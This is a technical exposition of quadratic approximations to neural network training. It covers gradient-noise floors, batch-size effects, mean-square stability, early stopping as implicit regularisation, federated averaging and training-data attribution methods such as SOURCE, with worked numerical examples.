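V∞ = ηc/(λ(2 − ηλ))

Starting from V = 0, the variance after t steps is V∞(1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ). In a flat mode, the iterate follows a random walk and its variance grows as η²ct.

The expected loss in a mode is ½λ times the mean square of the offset:

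½λ(1 − ηλ)²ᵗx₀² + (1 − (1 − ηλ)²ᵗ) · ηc/(2(2 − ηλ))

The first term is the noiseless loss. The second grows to a floor that further training at the same learning rate does not remove. Halving η roughly halves the floor in flat modes but also halves the convergence speed. Doubling the batch size halves c, and therefore the floor, but uses twice the data per step.

Suppose c = 0.1 in each of the three modes and η = 0.15. The offset's standard deviation settles at 0.055 in the steep mode and 0.87 in the shallow mode, but the steep mode still contributes about two thirds of the loss floor, 0.015 out of 0.023. The noiseless loss reaches 0.024 at step 10, so from about that point noise determines much of the loss and a noiseless forecast is too low.

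Momentum raises the noise floor. In flat modes, the floor equals that of plain gradient descent at the effective learning rate, so at β = 0.9 it is ten times higher than without momentum. When the noise is large enough to force a small learning rate, momentum therefore has no advantage over plain gradient descent with a higher learning rate.

### The noisy quadratic model and batch size

*Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) uses these formulas to predict how batch size affects training. Its noisy quadratic model has 10,000 modes with curvatures 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. The noise covariance has the same eigenvectors as the Hessian, and the noise variance in each mode is the curvature divided by the batch size. This last assumption comes from a theoretical argument that the covariance of the gradients is close to the Hessian when the network's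 predictions are close to the true distribution. In the paper's measurements, it held closely for a convolutional network and moderately well for a Transformer.

They tuned the learning rate for each batch size and computed how many steps the model needs to reach a target loss, which takes seconds. The model predicted the following:

- Doubling the batch halves the number of steps up to a critical batch size, beyond which larger batches help less and less. The best learning rate also grows in proportion to the batch at first, then levels off.
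- Momentum makes no difference at small batch sizes but raises the critical batch size.
- Preconditioning raises it further, and also helps a little at small batch sizes.
- Averaging the weights over recent steps saves steps at small batch sizes, where noise dominates, and becomes redundant at large ones.

They then trained five kinds of network on image classification and language modelling, using plain gradient steps, momentum, Adam, and K-FAC, an optimiser that preconditions with an approximate curvature matrix for each layer. The results broadly matched the model's predictions. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, and momentum helped only at large batches. Adam and K-FAC needed fewer steps at the smallest batch size for some networks but not for all. These experiments compared optimisers with every learning rate tuned, so they do not show that the model predicts the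 loss curve of a particular run.

Meterez and colleagues have since found signs of the noise-dominated regime in language models. They fitted the loss of their tuned runs with a curve that approaches a common floor as 1/t^γ. Nearly all the runs had γ close to 1, so their loss above the floor fell roughly as 1/t, as the noise term does when the weights are averaged.

*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) uses the quadratic model to explain why no single rule for adjusting the learning rate to the batch size works everywhere. It studies Muon, an optimiser that replaces each weight matrix's update with a nearly orthogonal matrix. In a single mode, this amounts to taking a step of fixed size η, with the direction set by the gradient's sign. If noise dominates, the sign is right only slightly more often than wrong, and its average grows as the square root of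 the batch size. η must then grow at the same rate to keep the distance moved per training example constant. If the signal dominates, the sign is almost always right, and η must grow in proportion to the batch size to make up for the smaller number of steps.

The ratio λ²/c, where c is the noise variance for a single example, determines which rule applies, so different modes of one network need different rules. Under Zhang and colleagues' assumption, this ratio equals the curvature, and the steepest modes need the learning rate to grow fastest.

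Dang and colleagues tested this on a language model. At intermediate checkpoints, they increased the batch size sixteenfold, from 128,000 to 2 million tokens, and raised the learning rate by the square-root rule. The loss became worse than in a run that continued with small batches. When they repeated the experiment but kept the small-batch updates in the 768 sharpest of about 85 million directions, the gap in loss over the next 1,024 steps shrank by 35 to 59.5 per cent. Using 768 random directions instead changed the gap by at most 3 per cent. Near the end of training, after the learning rate had decayed, keeping the small-batch updates in the sharpest directions had no significant effect, possibly because they chose the directions by curvature alone, without measuring the noise.

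They also proved that on some two-mode quadratics, gradient descent beats Newton's method at batch size 1 but loses to it at a large batch size, even when each uses its best learning rate and momentum. Newton's method divides by the curvature, which speeds up the flat mode but amplifies its noise. The ranking also changed with batch size in their language-model runs, where the matrix preconditioner SOAP reached a lower loss than Shampoo, another matrix preconditioner, for batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, but a higher loss at 2 million.

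### When the curvature also varies between batches

Additive noise cannot make a stable mode unstable. But each batch also has its own Hessian H_B, and the matrix that multiplies the offset then changes at random from step to step:

θₜ₊₁ − θ* = (I − ηH_B)(θₜ − θ*) − ηr_B

Here r_B is the batch's gradient at the stationary point θ* of the full quadratic, which averages to zero. If the batches are independent, the mean offset still follows (I − ηH)ᵗ. The matrix of mean squares and products of the offsets, Σ, follows

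Σₜ₊₁ = E[(I − ηH_B)Σₜ(I − ηH_B)] + η²C

where E is the average over batches and C is the covariance of r_B. (If the mean offset is not zero, there is also a cross term, which does not affect the stability limit below.) The training process is mean-square stable if the average squared distance from θ* stays bounded.

For a single weight, let h be the curvature of a random batch, with mean λ and variance u. Each step multiplies the mean square by

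E[(1 − ηh)²] = (1 − ηλ)² + η²u

which is below 1 if

η < 2λ/(λ² + u)

With u = 0 this is the usual limit, 2/λ. Any variation in curvature between batches lowers it.

If a batch contains B independent examples, u is the variance between examples divided by B. If a weight's curvature is 100 for one example in a hundred and zero for the rest, its mean curvature is 1 and the variance between examples is 99.

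| Batch size | Largest stable η | η/B at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0200 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.0183 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 1.82 | 0.0018 |
| no batch noise | 2 | 0 |

At small batch sizes, the limit on η is nearly proportional to B, so it is effectively a limit on η/B. At large batch sizes, the limit on η approaches 2/λ, and increasing B further makes little difference.

Mulayoff and Michaeli (2023), in *Exact Mean Square Linear Stability Analysis for SGD*, derived the exact stability limit on η for any number of weights, near a minimum where no single example's loss has negative curvature. They proved that this limit never falls as the batch size grows. They also showed that it is the same for a simpler process that takes a single-example step with probability about 1/B and a full-batch step otherwise, which explains why moderate batches are already almost as stable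 as the full data set. When they trained small networks on handwritten digits, the final sharpness was well below 2/η for very small batches but almost equal to it for batches of 32 or more.

Meterez and colleagues restate the result in terms of η and η/B. Stability requires η below 2/λ_max and η/B below a limit that depends on how much the curvature varies between examples, so the stable region lies inside a rectangle. For a single weight, the largest stable η falls linearly as η/B rises, and the region is a triangle. In a network, the direction of highest curvature and the one whose curvature varies most between examples may be different, and the region then looks more like a rectangle with a rounded corner. The largest stable η grows roughly in proportion to B at small batch sizes and levels off at large ones.

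### Mean-square and Lyapunov stability

The mean square can be a poor guide to a typical run. Meterez and colleagues illustrate this with two training examples whose losses are ½θ² and (3/2)θ². With η = 1 and batch size 1, each step multiplies θ by 0 or −2, with equal probability. The mean square of θ doubles at every step, but a run stays nonzero for t steps only if it draws −2 every time, which has probability 2⁻ᵗ. After ten steps, one run in 1,024 is at 1,024 times its starting value and all the others are at zero.

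A second criterion, Lyapunov stability, describes the typical run and requires the average of log‖θ‖ to stay bounded above. For one weight without additive noise, the weight shrinks in the long run if the average of log|1 − ηh| is negative. By Jensen's inequality, every mean-square stable process is also Lyapunov stable, but the converse is false. In the example, the mean square is stable up to η = 0.8 and the mean up to η = 1, while the typical run shrinks at any η below 4/3.

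The typical run can also become stable again as the learning rate rises. If the two curvatures are 1 and 10, its distance from the minimum shrinks for η below 0.23, grows between 0.23 and 0.87, and shrinks again between 0.87 and 1.1. Near η = 1, a step on the flatter loss lands almost exactly on the minimum, which more than offsets the growth from steps on the other loss. Mean-square stability is lost at η = 0.218 and does not return at larger η.

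Which criterion matters for a real network is less clear. Mulayoff and Michaeli point out that a theory based on the typical run predicts convergence at step sizes far beyond 2/λ_max, which did not happen in extensive experiments. However, Meterez and colleagues found language-model checkpoints at which a run on the quadratic was stable but became unstable when they halved both η and B. This cannot happen under the mean-square criterion, because halving both lowers η and leaves η/B unchanged. Rare runs also matter in practice because a single large excursion can take the weights out of the region where the quadratic approximation is valid, even if the formula predicts that they will come back.

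For a network with n weights, the matrices in the exact mean-square limit have n² rows, so computing the limit is infeasible for large networks. The limit also depends on the variation between batches, so comparing the sharpness with 2/η is not enough to determine stability. Cai et al. and Meterez et al. therefore simulate the process from a checkpoint, training on each batch's quadratic approximation of the loss at several learning rates and recording which runs diverge.

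## Using the formula: learning rates, early stopping, local training and data influence

### The best constant learning rate

The stability limits so far rule learning rates out. On a quadratic whose curvatures all lie between λ_min and λ_max, both positive, the closed form also picks out the best one. The size of the step factor 1 − ηλ is largest at one end of the range or the other. Raising η speeds up the flattest mode, but beyond 1/λ_max it slows down the steepest, so the slowest mode is as fast as possible when the two shrink equally:

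1 − ηλ_min = ηλ_max − 1

η = 2/(λ_min + λ_max)

At this learning rate, both modes shrink at each step by the factor

(λ_max − λ_min)/(λ_max + λ_min) = (κ − 1)/(κ + 1)

where κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number. For large κ the factor is about 1 − 2/κ, so reducing every offset tenfold takes about 1.15κ steps. The three-mode example, with curvatures 10, 1 and 0.01, has κ = 1,000. Its best learning rate is 0.1998, which gives a factor of 0.998. With the best momentum setting, √κ takes the place of κ, and the factor falls to the 0.939 of the previous section.

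A learning rate of 0.1998 is best only in the very long run. It gives the steepest mode a step factor of −0.998, so that mode hardly shrinks, and after ten steps the loss has fallen only from 5.5 to 4.8. At a learning rate of 0.165 it would be 0.019. The 0.1998 rate gives the lower loss only after about 10,000 steps, by which time both losses are below 10⁻¹⁶. For a run of known length, it makes more sense to put the number of steps t into the loss formula and minimise over the learning rate η.

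Real networks pose a further problem because their smallest curvatures are close to zero or negative. As λ_min goes to zero, the formula approaches 2/λ_max, which is the stability limit. A common alternative is η = 1/λ_max, which requires only the sharpness. One step on a quadratic changes the loss by at most −η‖g‖² + ½η²λ_max‖g‖². This bound is lowest at η = 1/λ_max, where it guarantees a decrease of at least ‖g‖²/(2λ_max).

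### Why resetting the rate to 1/sharpness did worse

The sharpness changes during training, so η could be reset to 1/sharpness before every step. Many researchers have regarded this as the ideal, though measuring the sharpness that often takes too much computation to be practical. Cohen and colleagues compared it with keeping η fixed at 1/sharpness as measured at initialisation. They used a network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained by full-batch gradient descent on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The fixed rate performed better, and it did so again when they replaced 1 by 1.9 in both rules, which brings the resetting rule almost up to the stability limit.

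Their explanation is that the sharpness tends to rise during training, so the resetting rule keeps cutting the learning rate and ends up taking steps that are too small. The fixed rate soon exceeds 2/sharpness, which would cause divergence under the quadratic approximation. The real network oscillates instead, and the benefit of longer steps in all the other directions apparently outweighs the harm from the oscillations. This result comes from a single network, but a second comparison in the paper supports it. With cross-entropy loss, training took 3,700 steps at a learning rate small enough to stay stable throughout, and 1,000 steps at a larger one.

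The derivation of 1/λ_max as the safe learning rate is correct for one step. Using it for a whole run assumes that the learning rate doesn't affect later curvature. But a high learning rate η holds the sharpness λ_max down to about 2/η, and cutting the rate lets the sharpness rise further.

### Early stopping as a filter

For a linear model with squared error, the loss really is quadratic, and the closed form holds for the whole run. Take the loss ‖Aθ − y‖²/(2n) on n examples, with Hessian AᵀA/n, and start at θ = 0. By the stationary-point formula, the weight along a mode after t steps is its final least-squares value multiplied by

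1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

So gradient descent acts as a filter that lets the steep modes through almost completely and holds back the flat ones. This can help when the targets are noisy. Noise of variance σ² adds a variance of σ²/(nλ) to the least-squares weight in a mode with eigenvalue λ, so the flat modes are the noisiest. Stopping early suppresses that noise, but also any real signal in the same modes.

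Ridge regression is the standard way to do this deliberately. It adds the penalty ½α‖θ‖² to the loss, which multiplies the least-squares weight in each mode by λ/(λ + α). In very flat modes this multiplier is about λ/α, and the multiplier from t steps of gradient descent is about ηtλ, so the two agree if α = 1/(ηt). The table compares them at η = 0.15.

| Curvature λ | 10 steps | Ridge, α = 0.667 | 100 steps | Ridge, α = 0.0667 |
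|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.938 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.600 | 1.000 | 0.938 |
| 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.130 | 0.779 | 0.600 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.139 | 0.130 |

Both methods hold back the same modes, but gradient descent has a sharper cut-off. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, show that the match becomes exact if each mode has its own penalty. Setting the two multipliers equal gives

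α(λ) = λr/(1 − r), with r = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ

provided that η is below 1/λ_max. After ten steps at η = 0.15, this penalty is 0.661 for a curvature of 0.01 and 0.245 for a curvature of 1, so early stopping penalises steep modes less than ridge regression does. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses this known penalty as a test case for a method that estimates the hidden penalties in a training procedure.

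Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani's main result compares the risk of gradient flow stopped at time τ with that of ridge regression with penalty α = 1/τ, where risk is the expected squared distance between the estimated and the true weights. In a mode with eigenvalue λ, let x = λτ. Gradient flow leaves out a share e⁻ˣ of the signal, which is never more than the share 1/(1 + x) that ridge leaves out, so gradient flow never has the larger bias. Gradient flow lets through at most 1.2985 times as much as ridge does, so its variance is at most 1.2985² ≈ 1.69 times ridge's. Summing over the modes shows that the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge at every stopping time, for any data matrix and any true weights.

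If both methods use their best settings and the true weights have no preferred direction, the ratio of average risks lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio was 1.0036.

Ridge regression is the best possible estimator in that last setting if the noise and the true weights are Gaussian, so early stopping can at most equal it. *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) finds a case in which gradient descent with the best penalty can become nearly statistically efficient if it runs for long enough, while gradient descent with the best stopping time cannot. But Ali and colleagues point out that gradient flow, rather than ridge, is the optimal estimator for Gaussian weights that tend to be larger in the steeper directions, in a proportion that depends on τ.

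These bounds hold for gradient flow, which approximates gradient descent. In the table, ten steps of gradient descent let through 1.34 times as much as ridge in the mode with curvature 1, which exceeds the flow's limit of 1.2985. Gradient descent follows the flow closely when the learning rate is small. For a neural network, the most important assumption is that the modes stay fixed. If they do, and none has negative curvature, t steps from a checkpoint θ₀ come close to minimising the quadratic approximation plus a penalty ‖θ − θ₀‖²/(2ηt), which pulls the parameters towards the checkpoint instead of towards zero.

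### Local training followed by averaging

In federated learning, many devices or organisations (the clients) train one model without pooling their data. In the usual algorithm, federated averaging, a server sends out the current weights x, each client takes K gradient steps on its own data, and the server averages the resulting weights. Taking several steps between averages reduces communication.

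Suppose that client i has a quadratic loss with curvature Aᵢ and minimum cᵢ. After K steps at learning rate γ, its weights are cᵢ + (I − γAᵢ)ᴷ(x − cᵢ), so it has moved by −Mᵢ(x − cᵢ), where

Mᵢ = I − (I − γAᵢ)ᴷ

The server's average is therefore

x_new = x − averageᵢ Mᵢ(x − cᵢ)

This is one step of gradient descent, with learning rate 1, on the average of the quadratics ½(x − cᵢ)ᵀMᵢ(x − cᵢ). Charles and Konečný (2020) call this average the surrogate loss in *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods*. Each client keeps its own minimum cᵢ, but the early-stopping filter Mᵢ replaces its curvature Aᵢ. With K = 1, Mᵢ is γAᵢ, so the surrogate has the same minimum as the true average loss. With more steps, Mᵢ levels off at 1 in the steep modes, so clients with high curvature lose some of their extra influence.

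One of their examples has two clients with losses ½(x − 1)² and (x − ½)². The second has twice the curvature of the first, so the average loss has its minimum at ⅔, closer to ½ than to 1. With learning rate γ = ½, the second client reaches its minimum in one step and stays there, while the first halves its distance to 1 at every step. If the server starts at 0 and each client takes K = 2 local steps, the first client ends at 0.75 and the second at 0.5, so their average is 0.625. Further rounds converge to 0.714.

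| Local steps K | Point of convergence | Distance from true minimum | Factor per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.048 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.746 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| ∞ | 0.75 | 0.083 | 0 |

Extra local steps make the process converge faster, but to a point that doesn't minimise the average loss. In the limit of many local steps, it reaches the plain average of the two clients' minima in one round, where the average loss is 12.5 per cent above its lowest value. A smaller client learning rate reduces the error. With K = 2 and γ = 0.1, for example, the process converges to 0.673. Gradually lowering γ during training removes the error.

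The stability of each client also needs checking separately, because the averaged process can converge even when a client's local steps diverge. At γ = 1.1 and K = 2, the second client's step factor is −1.2, so its local steps diverge. The averaged process still converges, but to 1.4, which is not between the two clients' minima.

*Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning* (Charles and Konečný, 2021) describes the trade-off between convergence speed and accuracy in terms of the surrogate loss's condition number. If all the clients' curvatures lie between 1 and 10, ten local steps at γ = 0.05 lower the bound on this condition number from 10 to 2.5. With the best server learning rate, each round then multiplies the error by 0.43 instead of 0.82. The paper also bounds the distance between the minima of the surrogate and the true loss, and this bound grows as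 the condition number falls. Server momentum speeds up convergence without increasing that distance, because it leaves the surrogate loss unchanged.

To test whether this also holds for a non-quadratic loss, they trained a convolutional network on the handwritten-character dataset FEMNIST, with 50 local steps per round. As the theory predicts, server momentum helped, and a penalty that keeps each client's weights close to the server's made little difference once they had tuned the learning rates.

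The same algebra makes the earlier comparison of meta-learning methods more precise. On a quadratic, the loss that MAML minimises with K local steps is ½(x − cᵢ)ᵀAᵢ(I − γAᵢ)²ᴷ(x − cᵢ). If γ is close to 1/λ_max, MAML gives almost no weight to the steepest modes, which local training can fix quickly. Reptile, which has the same surrogate as federated averaging, gives them the most weight. This difference disappears as γ goes to zero, because both surrogates approach a multiple of the ordinary loss.

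The minimum is displaced only because curvature differs between clients. If every client had the same Hessian, the surrogate and the true loss would both have their minimum at the average of the cᵢ, however much the clients' data differed. The prediction assumes that each client's curvature stays fixed during its K steps, which is more plausible for five small steps than for several passes over a client's data.

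### How one training example changes the final weights

Training data attribution asks how a trained model would have behaved without some of its training examples. Retraining answers the question directly, but every question then takes a new training run. The closed form gives an estimate from derivatives instead. Put a weight of 1 + ε on the loss of example m, so that ε = 0 is the actual run and ε = −1 removes the example. With N examples, the gradient becomes g(θ) + (ε/N)g_m(θ), where g_m is the gradient of that example's loss. Differentiating the gradient descent step with respect to ε, and writing uₜ for dθₜ/dε, gives

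uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηH)uₜ − (η/N)g_m(θₜ)

This is the recursion for the displacement from θ₀, with g_m/N in place of g₀. If g_m keeps the same value throughout and H is invertible, the sum is the same as before:

uₜ = −(1/N)(I − (I − ηH)ᵗ)H⁻¹g_m

Removing the example changes the final weights by about −uₜ. The dot product of this change with the gradient of some output, such as the loss on a test example, is the predicted change in that output.

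If all the step factors are between −1 and 1, the power goes to zero as t grows, and the change in the weights approaches (1/N)H⁻¹g_m. This is the classical influence function, which dates from Hampel's 1974 work in statistics and which Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It assumes that training has converged to a unique minimum, and the resulting error is largest in flat modes. In the shallow mode of the running example, with curvature 0.01 and η = 0.15, H⁻¹ multiplies the gradient by 100. The finite-training formula multiplies it by 1.49 after ten steps and by 78 after a thousand.

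Suppose a model has one weight θ and ten training examples with losses 0.05(θ − yᵢ)², where the yᵢ average 1 and one of them is 3. Ten steps of gradient descent from θ = 0 at η = 0.15 reach θ = 0.140. Training without the example at yᵢ = 3, but still dividing the summed loss by ten, reaches 0.099, which is 0.0414 lower. The finite-training formula, with g_m averaged over the ten steps, predicts a fall of 0.0412. The classical formula, applied at the final weight as people normally do with neural networks, predicts a fall of 0.286, about seven times the actual one.

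The multiplier (1 − (1 − ηλ)ᵗ)/λ behaves much like 1/(λ + 1/(ηt)), so stopping after t steps resembles adding the constant 1/(ηt) to every curvature before inverting, as in ridge regression. Users of influence functions usually add such a constant, known as damping, and choose its size by trial. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that the learning rate and the length of training already determine a value for it.

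### SOURCE: a separate quadratic for each stretch of training

H and g_m both change during a real training run. Differentiating through every step would account for this, but it requires storing the weights at each step. Bae et al. report that the largest network anyone had differentiated through this way had 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, instead divides the run into a few segments and uses one average Hessian, gradient and learning rate for each.

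A segment of K steps makes its own contribution to the change in the weights:

r = (1/N)(I − exp(−ηKH))H⁻¹g_m

The exponential approximates (I − ηH)ᴷ, which requires small ηλ. Each later segment then multiplies this contribution by its own S = exp(−ηKH). With three segments, the total is

S₃S₂r₁ + S₃r₂ + r₃

Less than one per cent of an earlier contribution survives a later segment in a mode with ηKλ = 5, compared with 90 per cent in a mode with ηKλ = 0.1. The effect of examples seen early in training therefore remains mainly in the flat directions. The formula also covers training on one dataset and then another, which influence functions have no separate terms for.

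To make this practical, Bae and colleagues used six saved checkpoints, two for each of three segments. They replaced H with EK-FAC, which approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix layer by layer and has easily computed eigenvectors. EK-FAC has no negative eigenvalues, so the exponentials cannot grow without bound.

They tested the predictions by training the network several times on each of 100 random halves of the training set and recording its average output on a test example. The score is the rank correlation between these averages and the predictions, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. The results on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, were as follows.

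| Method | One trained network | Average over ten networks |
|---|---|---|
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| SOURCE, with weights averaged in each segment | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| Influence functions | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| TracIn (products of gradients at checkpoints) | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Hydra (differentiates through training with H set to zero) | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The last row shows how much the curvature matters, since Hydra follows the whole trajectory and leaves out only H. SOURCE also scored highest on the other tasks, which ranged from small regressions to language modelling with the 120-million-weight GPT-2. The exception was a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, when each method averaged its predictions over ten networks.

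SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the classical assumptions fail. For networks trained for only three epochs on partly mislabelled data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In linear regression, where the loss is exactly quadratic, the gap between SOURCE and influence functions narrowed as the number of epochs grew, as the formula predicts. Every method was much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example, although retraining is a noisy measure of such a small change.

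*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formulas but computes the inverse Hessian-vector products more accurately. The vector (G + δI)⁻¹v, where δ is the damping, minimizes a quadratic with curvature G + δI, so gradient descent can find it. Stopping after J iterations at learning rate a adds an unintended damping of about 1/(aJ), which mostly affects the flat directions, because the early-stopping filter applies to this calculation too. Plain gradient descent can need thousands of iterations. The paper's method, ASTRA, uses EK-FAC as a preconditioner and usually converged in fewer than 200.

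Influence functions computed this way scored about 0.5 in many settings, and often 0.6 after averaging over several networks. The largest gain was on the convolutional network, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 to 0.6. EK-FAC makes extra simplifications for convolutional layers, which may also account for SOURCE's one exception. When Wang and colleagues kept only the components of the solution in the steeper directions, the scores fell. This fits Meterez and colleagues' finding that the flat modes together account for most of the loss that training can still remove.

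SOURCE relies on segments short enough for curvature and gradients to stay roughly constant within each one. Bae and his co-authors warn that this may fail during the pretraining of large transformers, when both can change drastically. More segments would help, but the computation grows with the number of checkpoints, and six checkpoints already take about six times as much computation as influence functions.

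## Testing how long the prediction holds

Every use of the closed form assumes that the curvature at the expansion point θ₀ still describes the loss some steps later. How quickly this assumption breaks down depends on the part of the gradient that the quadratic misses. At step k of the real run, that part is

rₖ = ∇L(θₖ) − g₀ − H(θₖ − θ₀)

### How errors build up

With this definition, a real gradient descent step is exactly

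θₖ₊₁ − θ₀ = (I − ηH)(θₖ − θ₀) − ηg₀ − ηrₖ

The predicted weights θ̂ₖ follow the same recursion without the last term. Subtracting one from the other gives a recursion for the gap eₖ = θₖ − θ̂ₖ:

eₖ₊₁ = (I − ηH)eₖ − ηrₖ

Both runs start at θ₀, so e₀ = 0, and after t steps

eₜ = −η Σₖ (I − ηH)ᵗ⁻¹⁻ᵏ rₖ

with k running from 0 to t − 1. The expansion is exact at θ₀, so r₀ = 0 and the first predicted step is always right. The gap between the true and the predicted gradient is Heₜ + rₜ.

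The gradient that the quadratic misses at each step enters the sum once, and every later step multiplies it by the mode's step factor. Old errors fade in modes where the factor's magnitude is well below 1, add up in flat modes, where the factor is close to 1, and grow in unstable modes, where its magnitude exceeds 1. The table shows the error if the quadratic misses a gradient of 0.01 at every step.

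| Curvature λ | η | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.008 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| −0.1 | 0.15 | 0.016 | 0.34 | 290,000 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 14 | 2.5 × 10³⁸ |

After ten steps, the unstable modes in the last two rows look no worse than the flat ones. In a real network, the weights usually stay bounded in these modes, so nearly all of the later growth is in the prediction.

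### How large the missed gradient can be

The size of rₖ depends on how far the weights have moved and how quickly the Hessian changes. Suppose that the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. Optimisation theory calls such a loss ρ-Hessian Lipschitz, as in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017). Along the straight line from θ₀ to θₖ, of length D, the Hessian at distance x differs from H by at most ρx. Adding up these differences along the line gives

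‖rₖ‖ ≤ ∫₀ᴰ ρx dx = ½ρD²

Integrating once more bounds the error in the loss by ρD³/6. *Distributed Learning in Non-Convex Environments* (2019) uses this form of the bound to follow training for a short time with a quadratic model.

If no step factor exceeds 1 in absolute value and no step is longer than s, then D is at most ks after k steps, and the error in the weights after t steps is at most ηρs²t³/6. For equal steps in one direction, the bound on the relative error grows in proportion to t², so doubling the number of steps quadruples it.

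In the one-weight example from the background section, gradient descent runs on θ cos(0.15πθ), starting at θ = 10 with η = 0.1.

| Step | True weight | Predicted weight | Missed gradient | Error in weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.53 | 9.53 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.11 | 9.10 | −0.36 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 8.76 | 8.72 | −0.65 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 8.24 | 8.05 | −1.17 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 7.60 | 6.86 | −1.83 | 0.75 |

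The Hessian changes fastest at the starting point, where ρ is 1.05. The bound on the missed gradient is 0.12 at step 1, close to the actual 0.11. The bound on the weight error after ten steps is 3.9, about five times the actual error, because it assumes every step is as long as the first.

Nobody knows ρ for a large network, but rₖ is easy to measure with one gradient at θₖ and one Hessian-vector product at θ₀, applied to the displacement θₖ − θ₀. Tracking rₖ along a real run shows at which step the approximation starts to fail, and projecting rₖ onto the measured modes shows along which modes it fails.

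The bound also suggests that the approximation can stay valid for many steps if the distance is kept small. The curvature part of the gradient grows in proportion to the distance, while the missed part grows with its square, so the relative error shrinks with the distance. *Escape saddle points by a simple gradient-descent based algorithm* (2021) uses this in a form of power iteration run with gradients. Before computing each gradient, the algorithm rescales the displacement to a fixed small length r, which keeps the relative deviation from the quadratic below ρr/ℓ, where ℓ is an upper limit on the curvature. A forecast of real training can't rescale the displacement, because it has to follow the actual weights.

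With Adam, the prediction also has an error from the preconditioner changing after the expansion point. *Escaping Saddle Points with Adaptive Gradient Methods* (2019) derives the same recursion with the preconditioner included and groups the remaining terms, including one for this change. If the change is at most proportional to the distance moved, the resulting error is at most proportional to the distance times the gradient. Close to the expansion point, this can exceed the error from the changing Hessian, which is proportional to the distance squared.

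### Why very wide networks stay nearly quadratic

In one theoretical case, the missed gradient stays small for the whole run. In 2019, Lee and colleagues proved that if a network with hidden layers of width m is trained on squared error with a learning rate below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), its outputs stay within order 1/√m of its linearisation's outputs, however long the run. Here λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the tangent kernel JJᵀ in the limit of infinite width. JJᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as JᵀJ.

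Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *On the linearity of large non-linear models*, explain why, starting with a network with one input x and one hidden layer:

f = (1/√m) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Here σ is a smooth activation function, the output weights vᵢ are fixed at 1 or −1, and training changes only the wᵢ. The derivative of f with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ′(wᵢx)x/√m. Its square is of order 1/m, and there are m weights, so the length of the gradient doesn't shrink as the network widens. The second derivative with respect to wᵢ is vᵢσ″(wᵢx)x²/√m. Each weight feeds its own neuron, so the mixed second derivatives are zero and the Hessian of the output is diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is its largest entry, which is of order 1/√m.

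To fit the training data, the output of a network of width m has to change by an amount that doesn't depend on m. The length of the output's gradient doesn't depend on m either, so the weights have to move a total distance that doesn't shrink as m grows. Over that distance, the gradient changes by only about 1/√m. Each individual weight also moves by only about 1/√m, and other researchers had given this as the reason for the linearity. Liu and colleagues point out that the relevant quantity is the total distance, which isn't small.

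When the output is nearly linear in the weights, the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀJ hardly changes under squared error, and the rest of the Hessian, the residual times the output's second derivatives, is close to zero. Under cross-entropy, the curvature of the loss changes with the predicted probabilities, although the output is still nearly linear in the weights.

The result depends on the architecture. If the network applies an activation function φ to its final output z, the Hessian of φ(z) contains the term φ″(z)∇z∇zᵀ, which doesn't shrink with width. Liu and colleagues also show that a narrow layer in the middle of an otherwise wide network generally destroys the near-linearity, even if that layer is linear.

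The gap can also close slowly as the network gets wider. For deep networks with ReLU activations, which set negative inputs to zero, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bounds the squared gap by m^(−1/3) times a polynomial in the depth and the training time, where m is the width. The bound on the gap itself therefore shrinks as m^(−1/6), so halving it at fixed depth and training time takes a network 64 times as wide, compared with four times as wide under the 1/√m rate.

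### How far practical networks depart from this

In 2019, Lee and colleagues trained a network with five hidden layers of 2,048 units on 256 images, and both its outputs and its individual weights closely followed the linearised prediction. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer also matched its linearisation when both were trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset. The gap between a network and its linearisation shrank with width but grew with the number of training examples. Lee and colleagues suggested that a surprising number of realistic networks may be in the regime where the linearisation is accurate, though some layers of modern networks may be far from it.

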